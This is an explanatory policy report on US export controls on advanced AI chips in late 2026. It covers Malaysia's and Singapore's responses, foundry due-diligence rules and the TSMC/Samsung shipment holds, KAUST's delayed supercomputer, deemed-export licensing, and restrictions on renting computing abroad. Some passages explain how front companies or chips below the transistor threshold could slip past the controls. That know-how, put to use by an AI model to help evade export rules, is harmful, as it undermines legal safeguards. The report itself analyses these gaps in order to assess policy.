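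On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the American rule. He also asked Washington for clarification and promised to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether anyone had illegally re-exported servers from Malaysia.

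The ministry later warned operators not to host the newly listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET's *Malaysian Firms Told To Avoid US-Blacklisted Companies Over NVIDIA Chip Issue*. At the time, Malaysia was negotiating with the United States to keep tariffs on its goods at or below 19%, so a dispute over chips could also have hurt those talks.

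Officials said investment was still on track because the large American cloud companies in the country qualify for the exception. Investors were less confident about local companies. Shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian utility that has moved into data centres, fell 10.4% on 26 November, the day of the report about Nvidia, while Malaysia's main share index rose more than 1.2%.

On 1 December Johari told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said. Customs officers need the names to check whether buyers re-export the equipment. The rule should give BIS much of this information, through suppliers' monthly reports on American-owned buyers and licence applications for everyone else, but American law generally keeps licensing information confidential. Johari also urged operators to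 go ahead with their projects, since the restrictions affect only the most advanced American chips. That will reassure companies building ordinary cloud services, but not those that have promised their customers H200s.

Singapore's ministries said on 17 November that they were discussing the rule's scope with American officials and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They said Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. As of 27 November, Gan had reported only that the government was still talking to businesses.

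### Diversion risk and the cost to lawful operators

The large volume of chips going to Southeast Asia is weak evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could more simply rent the chips. The National Law Review's article argues that there was little reason to divert chips when renting them appeared to be legal, though it says some diversion probably took place. The import figures better support the case for the limit on renting, because they suggest that Chinese companies were getting substantial computing power in the region despite the controls.

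The case for licensing every sale to the five countries rests more on incidents like the smuggling that investigators suspect at Megaspeed. Limits on how data centres use their chips work only if suppliers know the truth about their customers, and smugglers will lie to them. A licence application at least gives American officials the buyer's name before the chips leave. If the requirement had existed earlier, suppliers would have had to apply before selling to Megaspeed in Singapore, and BIS could have refused or asked for a check.

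How much that would have helped depends on how well BIS reviews applications. BIS received applications for H200 sales to China that named installers whose Chinese offices reporters later found empty, and it may have approved some of them. Applications from five more countries will not make such checks more thorough unless BIS also gets more licensing officers.

An independent Malaysian company with no Chinese customers has to wait for a licence just like a company that resells chips to China, while American-owned competitors can keep buying. No one has published how much of Malaysia's planned capacity belongs to independent companies, so the RM385.7 billion figure measures the size of the industry, not the likely loss. Analysts at Fitch Ratings expect data centre investment across the Asia-Pacific region to slow and become more selective.

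BIS had less restrictive options for operators willing to disclose their records. It could have drawn up a list of approved buyers, as it did for the UAE in July. The validated end-user scheme for data centres, which BIS abolished in the same November rule, would have let an approved operator in Johor buy without a licence for each order. BIS could still admit data centres through its general validated end-user programme. Without such an arrangement, each order by a local buyer has to go through the ordinary licensing queue. If a supplier had filed an application for a Malaysian customer on 1 December and BIS had registered it that day, a decision would have come at the beginning of February at the average 2025 pace, and the legal deadline would have been 1 March.

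## Chip designers whose production was held after November 2026

The rule that introduced licence requirements for Johor's data centres also affected chip designers, most of which own no factory. They send their designs to a foundry such as TSMC, which prints them onto silicon wafers. A packaging company then cuts up the wafers, seals the chips in casings and tests them. Within days of the rule taking effect on 19 November 2026, news reports described TSMC and Samsung holding back finished chips, including some for designers outside China.

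### The presumption for advanced chips

A foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometre" generation or below is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a, the upper tier of the AI chip controls, until someone the rules accept shows otherwise. Logic chips do calculations rather than store data. The nanometre figure names a manufacturing generation, and a lower number means smaller transistors.

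The 16 and 14 nm generations are about ten years old and are used in phones, televisions and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Foundries make most leading AI processors at 7 nm or below. The presumption therefore covers many chips that would not be used in data centres.

BIS introduced the due diligence rule for foundries in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and foundries had to comply from the end of that month. Wilson Sonsini's *New BIS Rule Expands Export Controls and Due Diligence Requirements* (2025) quotes the bureau's finding that "more safeguards are needed" to keep advanced computing chips from China and others. A foundry can count the transistors on a chip, but it relies largely on its customer to learn what the chip will do and who will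 use it. A front company could order an AI processor for a Chinese developer and describe it as a car chip.

In November 2026, BIS changed the list of people who could overcome the presumption. The presumption itself was already 22 months old, though Tom's Hardware describes it as new.

### Who could overcome it before November 2026

The January 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) both set out:

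- Datasheet. An "approved" or "authorized" designer gives the foundry a datasheet or other attestation that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits.
- Transistor count by the foundry. If the foundry also packages the chip, and does so outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the finished product has too few transistors to be a large AI chip.
- Transistor count by a packaging company. A packager on BIS's approved list can attest the same thing.

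The limit was 30 billion transistors for a chip without high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion and a high-end phone processor has around 20 billion, so phone chips passed easily. Any designer, including a Chinese one, could benefit from a transistor count under the limit, because the foundry or packager vouched for the chip.

Approved designers are companies that BIS has listed by name. The bureau has judged that they present a low risk of diversion, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. The End-user Review Committee, which includes several departments, decides on designers' applications. The list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no mainland Chinese firm, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

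Designers get authorized status based on where they are headquartered, which must be Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5. A Japanese start-up unknown to BIS can therefore vouch for its own chip, but this arrangement is temporary. It was due to change on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. Designers must apply for approved status by then, and applicants may count as authorized for another 180 days, until about the end of June 2027.

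BIS said it needed the extension partly to process the applications it already had. It expected the extra eight months to add only 20 approved designers. If the committee has not decided on the Japanese start-up's application when the 180 days run out, the start-up will lose the right to vouch for its chip, even though no one has refused its application.

### What the November rule removed

BIS no longer lets chip designers rely on either transistor count if they or their ultimate parent's headquarters are in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five newly controlled countries, which include Singapore. According to the National Law Review, these designers must now generally be approved or authorized, and foundries should recheck every customer's location and ultimate parent.

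BIS also added a requirement that foundries get a licence to send a chip anywhere, including to a buyer in Germany, if the chip still counts as 3A090.a and its designer is neither approved nor authorized.

| Designer | Ways to overcome the presumption before 19 November 2026 | Ways since |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another approved company | Datasheet, transistor count | No change |
| Unlisted start-up in Japan with no foreign parent | Datasheet, transistor count | No change until 31 December, when it must have applied for approval to keep using its datasheet |
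| Unlisted start-up in Singapore | Transistor count | None unless BIS approves the designer |
| Unlisted design office in Osaka with a parent in Shanghai | Transistor count | None unless BIS approves the designer |

### An Israeli start-up with a 7 nm chip

Holland & Knight singles out Israel in its alert because Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized. The firm expects them to "immediately experience disruption" unless they already have approved status.

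Take a start-up in Tel Aviv that designs a camera chip for cars. TSMC makes and packages it at 7 nm in Taiwan and ships it to a parts maker in Germany. The chip performs 50 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 400, a twelfth of the 4,800 limit. It has ten billion transistors, and the company has no Chinese owner or customer. At TSMC the order goes through these steps:

1. The chip is a logic chip made below 16/14 nm, so TSMC must presume that it is an AI chip.
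2. The start-up is not on the approved list.
3. Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so the start-up is not authorized either. Its datasheet shows a TPP of 400, but TSMC cannot rely on it.
4. Until 18 November, TSMC could have counted the transistors and shipped the chip. That is apparently no longer possible.
5. The chip therefore counts as 3A090.a, and TSMC needs a licence to send it to Germany.

The "apparently" in step 4 concerns Israel's country groups. Israel is in D:4, the missile-technology group, which would bar its companies from relying on the transistor count. But when BIS extended the AI chip licences to D:4 in 2023, it exempted D:4 countries that were also in A:6, a list of less close partners that includes Israel. The National Law Review's account of the foundry changes mentions no such exemption, and Holland & Knight's warning is easiest to explain if there is none. In that case,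 if the older exemption still applies to chip imports, an Israeli company could buy H100s without a licence but would need one for a camera chip of its own design.

With its order on hold, the start-up could sensibly apply for both approved status and an export licence. Approved status would also cover its later designs. A Japanese applicant can have 180 days of cover while the committee decides, but the start-up would not get this because authorized status is closed to Israeli companies. An export licence would cover a stated quantity of this chip. If BIS had registered a licence application on 19 November and worked at its 2025 average pace, it would have answered on 20 January 2027. The 90-day limit would run out on 17 February.

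The start-up could also ask BIS to classify its chip. TSMC might still refuse to ship, because a BIS classification is not among the three ways ArentFox Schiff lists to overcome the presumption. Moving the design to 28 nm would take it outside the presumption, but the chip would be larger and use more power, and the engineers would have to repeat much of their work.

Who owns a chip designer can matter more than where its engineers work. Nvidia and Apple both employ chip designers in Israel, but because both are on the approved list, the rule should not hold up their chips. The UAE has been in A:5 since July, so under the country test an Emirati designer would seem to qualify as authorized where an Israeli one does not, unless BIS made an exception for the UAE here as it did for imports of AI chips.

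### The halts at TSMC and Samsung

TSMC has confirmed very little. It told Reuters on 20 November that it knew of the new regulations and would comply with them as applicable, and did not comment on market rumours. Neither TSMC nor Samsung had answered a request for comment when Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* appeared. All the details of the halts come from unnamed sources.

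The Financial Times reported on 19 November that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they were pausing some deliveries while they applied for licences. The pause extended to consumer electronics, including phone processors. Asianet Newsable, relaying the story, names Baidu's chip unit Kunlun and ByteDance as Chinese customers of Samsung, and the phone makers Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo as customers of TSMC. The report did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to Kunlun or ByteDance.

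Two people told Reuters that TSMC had instructed its staff to stop affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to The Straits Times. Under the instructions, Chinese designers may generally still use the 28 and 40 nm generations, but without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory into one fast unit. Staff must also look more closely at each customer's locations, parent company, main shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. This also applies to orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

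Nikkei Asia reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that TSMC had put several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their compliance. The newspaper's source mentioned smartphone processors, chips for autonomous driving and other consumer electronics, and expected the delays to affect start-ups in many Asian countries. Tom's Hardware notes that televisions can contain 16 nm chips, but no report identifies a television maker whose chips TSMC held.

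The reports of TSMC's halts are compatible but describe different kinds of stoppage. A Chinese phone company's order needs a licence, so once TSMC has applied, the delay is on the US government's side and can become a licence hold. A Korean or German designer whose documents TSMC is still checking faces a shipment halt, which it can shorten by proving to TSMC where its headquarters and owners are.

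There is no public count of the chips held. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that Tom's Hardware did not give the number of shipments or the length of the holds. All these reports date from the rule's first four days, when a hold could not yet have lasted long, and none describes a release. An industry insider told the Financial Times that BIS would probably approve licences for phone chips but that the process could significantly delay manufacturing. The 62-day average for 2025 supports the insider's warning about delays. A phone maker that planned to sell a new model at Chinese New Year, on 6 February 2027, might get its processors only two or three weeks before.

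### Chinese orders and designers with no link to China

A controlled chip could pass the transistor-count test even if its transistors were counted accurately. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, has about 54 billion transistors, a TPP of about 4,990 and an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.04. A chip built like half an A100 would have the same density, a TPP of about 2,500 and 27 billion transistors. It would exceed the 3A090.a limits for smaller chips (a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92) but have fewer than 30 billion transistors. A Chinese company could make up for the smaller size by buying more of these chips.

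How much Chinese designers used this gap is uncertain. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips. Martin Lau, president of Tencent, warned investors that the new November restrictions could slow the next generation of AI models in the short term, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. His warning covered the whole package, including the limits on rented computing, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of the foundry changes alone.

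The case for including designers outside China is that a front company can register anywhere. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had closed the transistor-count option only to companies with a Chinese address or parent, a Chinese developer could have ordered through a shell company in Singapore whose real owner TSMC could not identify. BIS also describes its aim more broadly than the news coverage does. According to the rule's summary, the change gives the government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced chip factories elsewhere. On that reading, the delay to the Israeli camera chip is a foreseeable consequence of the policy.

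The rule accepts an unexamined German designer's own datasheet, while an Israeli designer with better records has to wait for a committee. A shell company could also register in Germany and use its own datasheet until 31 December. After that date the gap narrows, because unlisted designers from allied countries keep this privilege only if they have applied for approval. For the first six weeks, however, the burden falls mainly on honest companies from countries without the privilege.

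BIS could have separated these designers from the suspect ones by other means. TSMC already checks owners, shareholders and shipping routes, and BIS could have let foundries rely on those checks for chips far below the limits. A camera chip with a TPP of 400 is of little use for training large AI models, whoever designed it. Such an exemption would be risky because the designer supplies the TPP figure, but a foundry could test a sample, as independent laboratories must do for H200s going to China.

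BIS's press release on the rule discusses remote access but does not mention foundries. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster wrote that industry had not generally expected some of its provisions, which would have major implications for many industries. Holland & Knight was still warning of disruption for Israeli designers on 1 December, so BIS had apparently not resolved the question by then.

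BIS can change the rule without waiting for public comments. In April it changed the deadline for authorized designers with a short final rule that took effect two days before the Federal Register published it. It could add Israel to the accepted home countries in the same way.

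## How licence holds affect AI researchers: a Saudi supercomputer, foreign staff and rented computing

Licence holds harm research groups in ways that are harder to see than lost sales, which a company can usually count. A university's chips may arrive late, an engineer may be unable to see the designs she was hired to work on, or an AI company may give up a cluster it planned to rent abroad.

### Shaheen III, from order to first users

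In September 2022 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American computer maker, announced that it would build a supercomputer called Shaheen III for King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. One part would use ordinary processors (CPUs) and the other graphics processors (GPUs), which are used to train AI models. For the GPU part, KAUST chose 2,816 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. HPE said the whole system would be fully operational in 2023, according to insideHPC's *Shaheen III* (2022).

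A year later, Lee (2023) told a supercomputing conference in *HPC AI Activities at KAUST and the Middle East* that KAUST expected the GPU part in 2024. BIS did not extend the chip licence requirement to Saudi Arabia until the following month, October 2023, so that rule cannot have caused this first delay.

The GPU part was not ready in 2024 either. KAUST took ownership of the chips from HPE in October 2025 and planned to open them to researchers from early 2026, according to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025). The planned opening was more than two years after HPE's original date and at least a year after Lee's.

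Licensing probably explains part of the second delay. Bloomberg's May 2024 report on the Gulf review mentioned a Saudi university's supercomputer that was waiting for a licence, which fits Shaheen III. KAUST confirms that BIS imposed licence conditions, but its statement doesn't give the application date, the approval date or the reason for the delay. BIS may have taken most of the time between early 2024 and October 2025, or it may have approved the chips much earlier and HPE may have needed the remaining time to build, ship and test the machine. HPE must have installed much of it before the transfer, because the GPU part ranked 18th in the November 2025 edition of TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. BIS therefore probably approved KAUST's 2,800 chips some months before the Commerce Department approved 35,000 for Humain.

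In the meantime, KAUST's researchers could use the CPU part, which started in 2023, and the university planned to retire its predecessor, Shaheen II, on 25 April 2024, according to KAUST. In the standard speed test, the CPU part reaches 35.6 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations per second) and the GPU part 122.8, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III Supercomputer*. Until 2026 the university therefore had less than a quarter of the speed it had ordered. This may have mattered little for climate or combustion models that run on CPUs. Groups that trained AI models had to keep sharing Ibex, KAUST's older and smaller cluster, or find chips elsewhere. By the time the new GPUs opened, Nvidia was already selling their successor, Blackwell.

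### Conditions on who may log in

The US licences also affected who could use the machines. KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) set terms for using the CPU part of Shaheen III and Ibex, both subject to US export rules. Researchers could use the CPU part only for education and research in listed fields, such as desalination, climate, health and data science. The university banned military and intelligence work and checked outside users against US sanctions lists.

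Outside organisations and their staff could apply if they came from a long list of countries, which included China and Russia but left out Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Any other organisation had to be approved by name in the American licence. Project leaders had to report on their work at least every three months. The document mixes licence conditions with the university's own policies, so readers cannot tell which of these rules BIS required.

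The GPU part has its own access arrangements. According to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), a guide dated 24 June, users reach the chips through a virtual desktop, and the system encrypts their working files. Both measures would make it harder to copy data out or share an account. The guide does not connect either to the licence.

These conditions matter for the later dispute over rented chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation in Washington, wrote in May that BIS could restrict what foreign data centres rent out by attaching conditions to chip licences, but had not historically used this power. BIS had, however, attached conditions to the licence for a university's research computer, which had fewer than 3,000 chips and was used by scientists.

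### Other universities

Shaheen III appears to be the only university supercomputer outside the core allied group whose wait for a licence is publicly known in any detail. One reason may be that few universities order thousands of advanced chips at once. Universities in many other countries also did not need a licence. A public university in Singapore or Brazil, for example, could buy H100s without one until 19 November 2026.

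Both now need a licence even for a single eight-chip server. A public university in São Paulo cannot use the exception for American-owned buyers, and the November rule makes no general exception for academic research. Universities also tend to buy through tenders and grants with fixed spending periods. If a university must spend a grant by June and BIS has not decided by then, the university may lose the money.

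### Foreign staff and deemed exports

A licence hold can also restrict a foreign national who already works in the United States, because showing that person controlled technology is a deemed export. Technology here means information needed to develop, make or use a product, such as a circuit layout or a recipe for etching silicon. An engineer can receive it by reading a file, inspecting a machine or listening in a meeting. Sharing controlled source code with a foreign national is also a deemed export, but sharing a compiled program is not.

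The licence rules that apply are those for the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The table applies this rule to engineers at an American chip company who want to see design files that need a licence for China and Iran but not for Canada.

| Engineer | Licence |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Needed |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Not needed |
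| Canadian citizen born in China | Not needed |
| Iranian whom the United States has accepted as a refugee | Not needed |

BIS is therefore stricter with companies than with people. Under the AI chip rules, it treats a design office in Canada as Chinese if the parent company is in Shanghai, but it treats an engineer who moved from Shanghai and became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

Most people who train AI models in the United States do not need a deemed-export licence. Running a program on an H100 does not reveal how to build one, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university can use the chips without a licence. When BIS rewrote the chip rules in October 2023, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirements. Chip companies need licences for foreign engineers mainly because of older national-security controls on know-how for designing and making chips. The AI Diffusion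 Rule's control on model weights, which BIS never enforced, might have brought AI companies closer to this licensing system.

### The exemption for fundamental research

Universities rely on an exemption for fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. Information from such research that is intended for publication falls outside the EAR, so a professor can discuss these results with a student from any country before they are published.

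The exemption depends on openness, so corporate researchers who intend to publish can use it too. A university project loses it if the sponsor can block publication, but not if the sponsor only reads a draft to remove its own trade secrets or to file a patent first.

The exemption covers what a project produces but not controlled information that someone else brings in. Suppose a chip manufacturer gives a laboratory its confidential process manual for a study of manufacturing defects. The laboratory can publish the study and discuss the findings with the whole group, but it may still need a licence before a Chinese student reads the manual. The exemption also does not cover equipment, so it could not have released KAUST's chips, however openly the university's scientists publish.

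### What is known about waiting times and hiring

Deemed-export applications go through the same review as shipments, with the same 90-day limit. The employer can hire the engineer before BIS decides. On the visa petition for most skilled workers, it must state whether a licence is needed and, if so, promise to keep the controlled technology from the employee until BIS grants one. During a hold, the company typically pays an engineer who cannot do the job it hired her for. It must restrict the meetings she attends and the files she can open.

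Neither the official 62-day average nor the 210-day median that exporters to China reported to CSIS gives a separate figure for foreign employees. If BIS registers an application for an engineer on 1 March, the answer would come on 2 May at the official average and on 27 September at the exporters' median. With dates that far apart, a company can hardly plan a chip project around the engineer.

The best evidence of harm to employees already at work is the trade consultant's account, in Export Compliance Daily, of clients who lost the use of deemed-export licences in spring 2025. There is no public count of the engineers affected. An effect on hiring is also plausible, but there is no public count of engineers who were waiting for a first licence or of employers who chose another candidate to avoid the wait.

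### Moonshot's Indonesian lease

Chinese AI companies depend on foreign data centres more directly. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had agreed to rent a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia for $150 million, starting as early as 2027. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, so Nvidia is not allowed to sell it to China. On 19 November 2026, the day BIS's rule on remote access took effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had withdrawn from the deal.

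The report of the deal relies on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had not publicly confirmed the deal, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões* (2026). The $150 million was for computing capacity, and the data centre's side would have owned the chips. The reports do not say whether Moonshot wanted the chips to train new models or to serve its users.

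Moonshot had reportedly agreed to pay about half the price, or $75 million, in advance. The typical share is 15%, which would have been $22.5 million. The Jakarta Post takes this as a sign of how badly the company needed computing power. It could also reflect the landlord's risk in taking a Chinese tenant that Washington might cut off.

The rule would have required a licence both because Indonesia is one of the five newly controlled countries and because the cluster was probably above the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers. The reports give no chip count, but a B300 unit costs about $600,000 outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If that unit is an eight-chip server, $150 million would buy 2,000 chips. This is a rough guide because the $150 million was rent, but 334 of the slower B200s would be enough to reach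 the limit.

None of the reports mentions a licence application. The 90-day transition for existing services did not cover Moonshot's cluster because it had not opened. To continue, the company would have had to leave tens of millions of dollars with a landlord who might wait months for a decision and then be refused. The lease therefore ended before BIS had an application to hold. Moonshot also suspended talks on other new deals, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily.

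### Where else a Chinese company could rent

Moonshot had also been in talks to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe, mainly to serve its models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The limit of 12 million TPP applies in Europe too, so a cluster of that size would now need a licence.

The rule does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. The Carnegie Endowment thought Chinese companies would most likely prefer data centres in other countries anyway, because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on American soil.

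Renting computing abroad was getting harder before the rule appeared. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had verbally told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to customers from outside China. The instruction, which Nvidia did not confirm, applied only to new deals. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk.

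The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned every application without action, according to ChinaTalk's report on files released by the House committee.

### How much of China's computing is rented

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research organisation, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the underlying figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. IFP measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same amount. By its count, China has access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents and rents 1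 million of them, or 22%, abroad. IFP forecasts that in 2027 China will rent 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or 32%.

These figures imply that rented chips would supply 1.8 million, or 43%, of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that China adds in 2027. The rule is a greater threat to that growth than to the computing Chinese companies already have. IFP made the forecast before the rule and used it to argue for tighter limits on renting, so the 2027 figure is an estimate of what could have happened without them.

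ChinaTalk also favours the rule and reaches a similar number with its own model. It puts remote access at about a fifth of China's computing in November 2026, down from its April estimate of more than a third. The estimate fell because ChinaTalk changed its model, so such figures depend heavily on method. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

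*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a far wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies do not publish who their customers are, and a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary. The IFP and ChinaTalk estimates are close to the bottom of King's range, so if they are wrong, China may well be renting much more.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The four companies could only have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones.

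### What a 76-day wait costs

The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that BIS took an average of 76 days to decide on licences for certain chips going to allies. A research group that waited that long for a cluster of 1,000 advanced chips would go without about 1.8 million chip-hours (1,000 × 76 × 24).

Meanwhile other developers train larger models. If the computing used for the largest models grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^(d/365) in d days. With fivefold yearly growth, the factor for a 76-day wait is 5^(76/365), or about 1.40, so the largest models use about 40% more computing by the end of the wait. Fivefold is somewhat high by one long-run measure: according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, which gives 34% for the same wait.

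| Delay | Chip-hours | Frontier growth at 4.1 times a year | Frontier growth at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, 38 days | 0.9 million | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 chips, 76 days | 1.8 million | 34% | 40% |
| 2,800 chips, one year | 24.5 million | 310% | 400% |

The last row uses the size of the GPU part of KAUST's supercomputer. The one-year period is an example, since no one has published how much of KAUST's delay came from the licence.

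The second row probably overstates the loss for a well-organised buyer. If the supplier files the application while builders are still finishing the data centre, part of the wait causes no delay. If half of the 76 days overlap with construction, the first row applies. Clusters also never run at full capacity around the clock, and a group can use the wait to prepare data and test code on fewer chips.

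The group can also rent computing. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, 1.8 million chip-hours cost about $5.5 million, which a company that has just bought 1,000 chips can afford. A university may have a grant that pays for equipment but not for rent. Moonshot could not rent instead, because the new rule restricted renting.

Even without renting, a late cluster does not lose all the chip-hours in the table. If it runs for five years from whatever day it starts, it does the same work 76 days later, on chips that have aged in the meantime. Computing that one tenant gives up can also go to another. After the November rule, Asia had more rental capacity than customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Researchers elsewhere in the region could therefore get some of the computing that Chinese companies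 lost, at lower prices.

Frontier growth matters most to companies competing to build the largest models. A KAUST group studying desalination membranes does not become 40% worse off when a California laboratory trains a larger model.

### Effects on research output

There appears to be no study that measures how licence holds affect research output, whether in papers, finished projects or researchers who move elsewhere. The closest work estimates effects on computing capacity. ChinaTalk calculates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops, China's largest clusters fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that ratio, the rule would have to stop roughly half of the rented computing to produce the six months in the article's title. ChinaTalk says its estimate covers only computing, and it expects a smaller gap in the quality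 of AI models.

Reports about release dates bear more directly on research. In the extreme case where Moonshot lost all its foreign computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, a person familiar with its operations said (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November but was behind schedule by the 26th. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027.

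The rule probably did not cause all of Zhipu's delay. It had been in force for a week, and the 90 days for existing data centres had barely begun. A model due in November should also have finished most of its training by then. Nvidia's earlier limits on renting may have contributed, as may American companies' efforts to stop distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these efforts would affect certain Chinese developers sooner, while limits on remote computing would mainly hurt the large training runs for new flagship models.

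KAUST would be a good place to measure the effect of a delay, because it requires scientists to acknowledge its supercomputing laboratory in papers that use its machines. A researcher could count these papers before and after the GPU part opened and compare fields that need GPUs with fields that do not. The new chips became available only in 2026, so few papers using them can have appeared yet.
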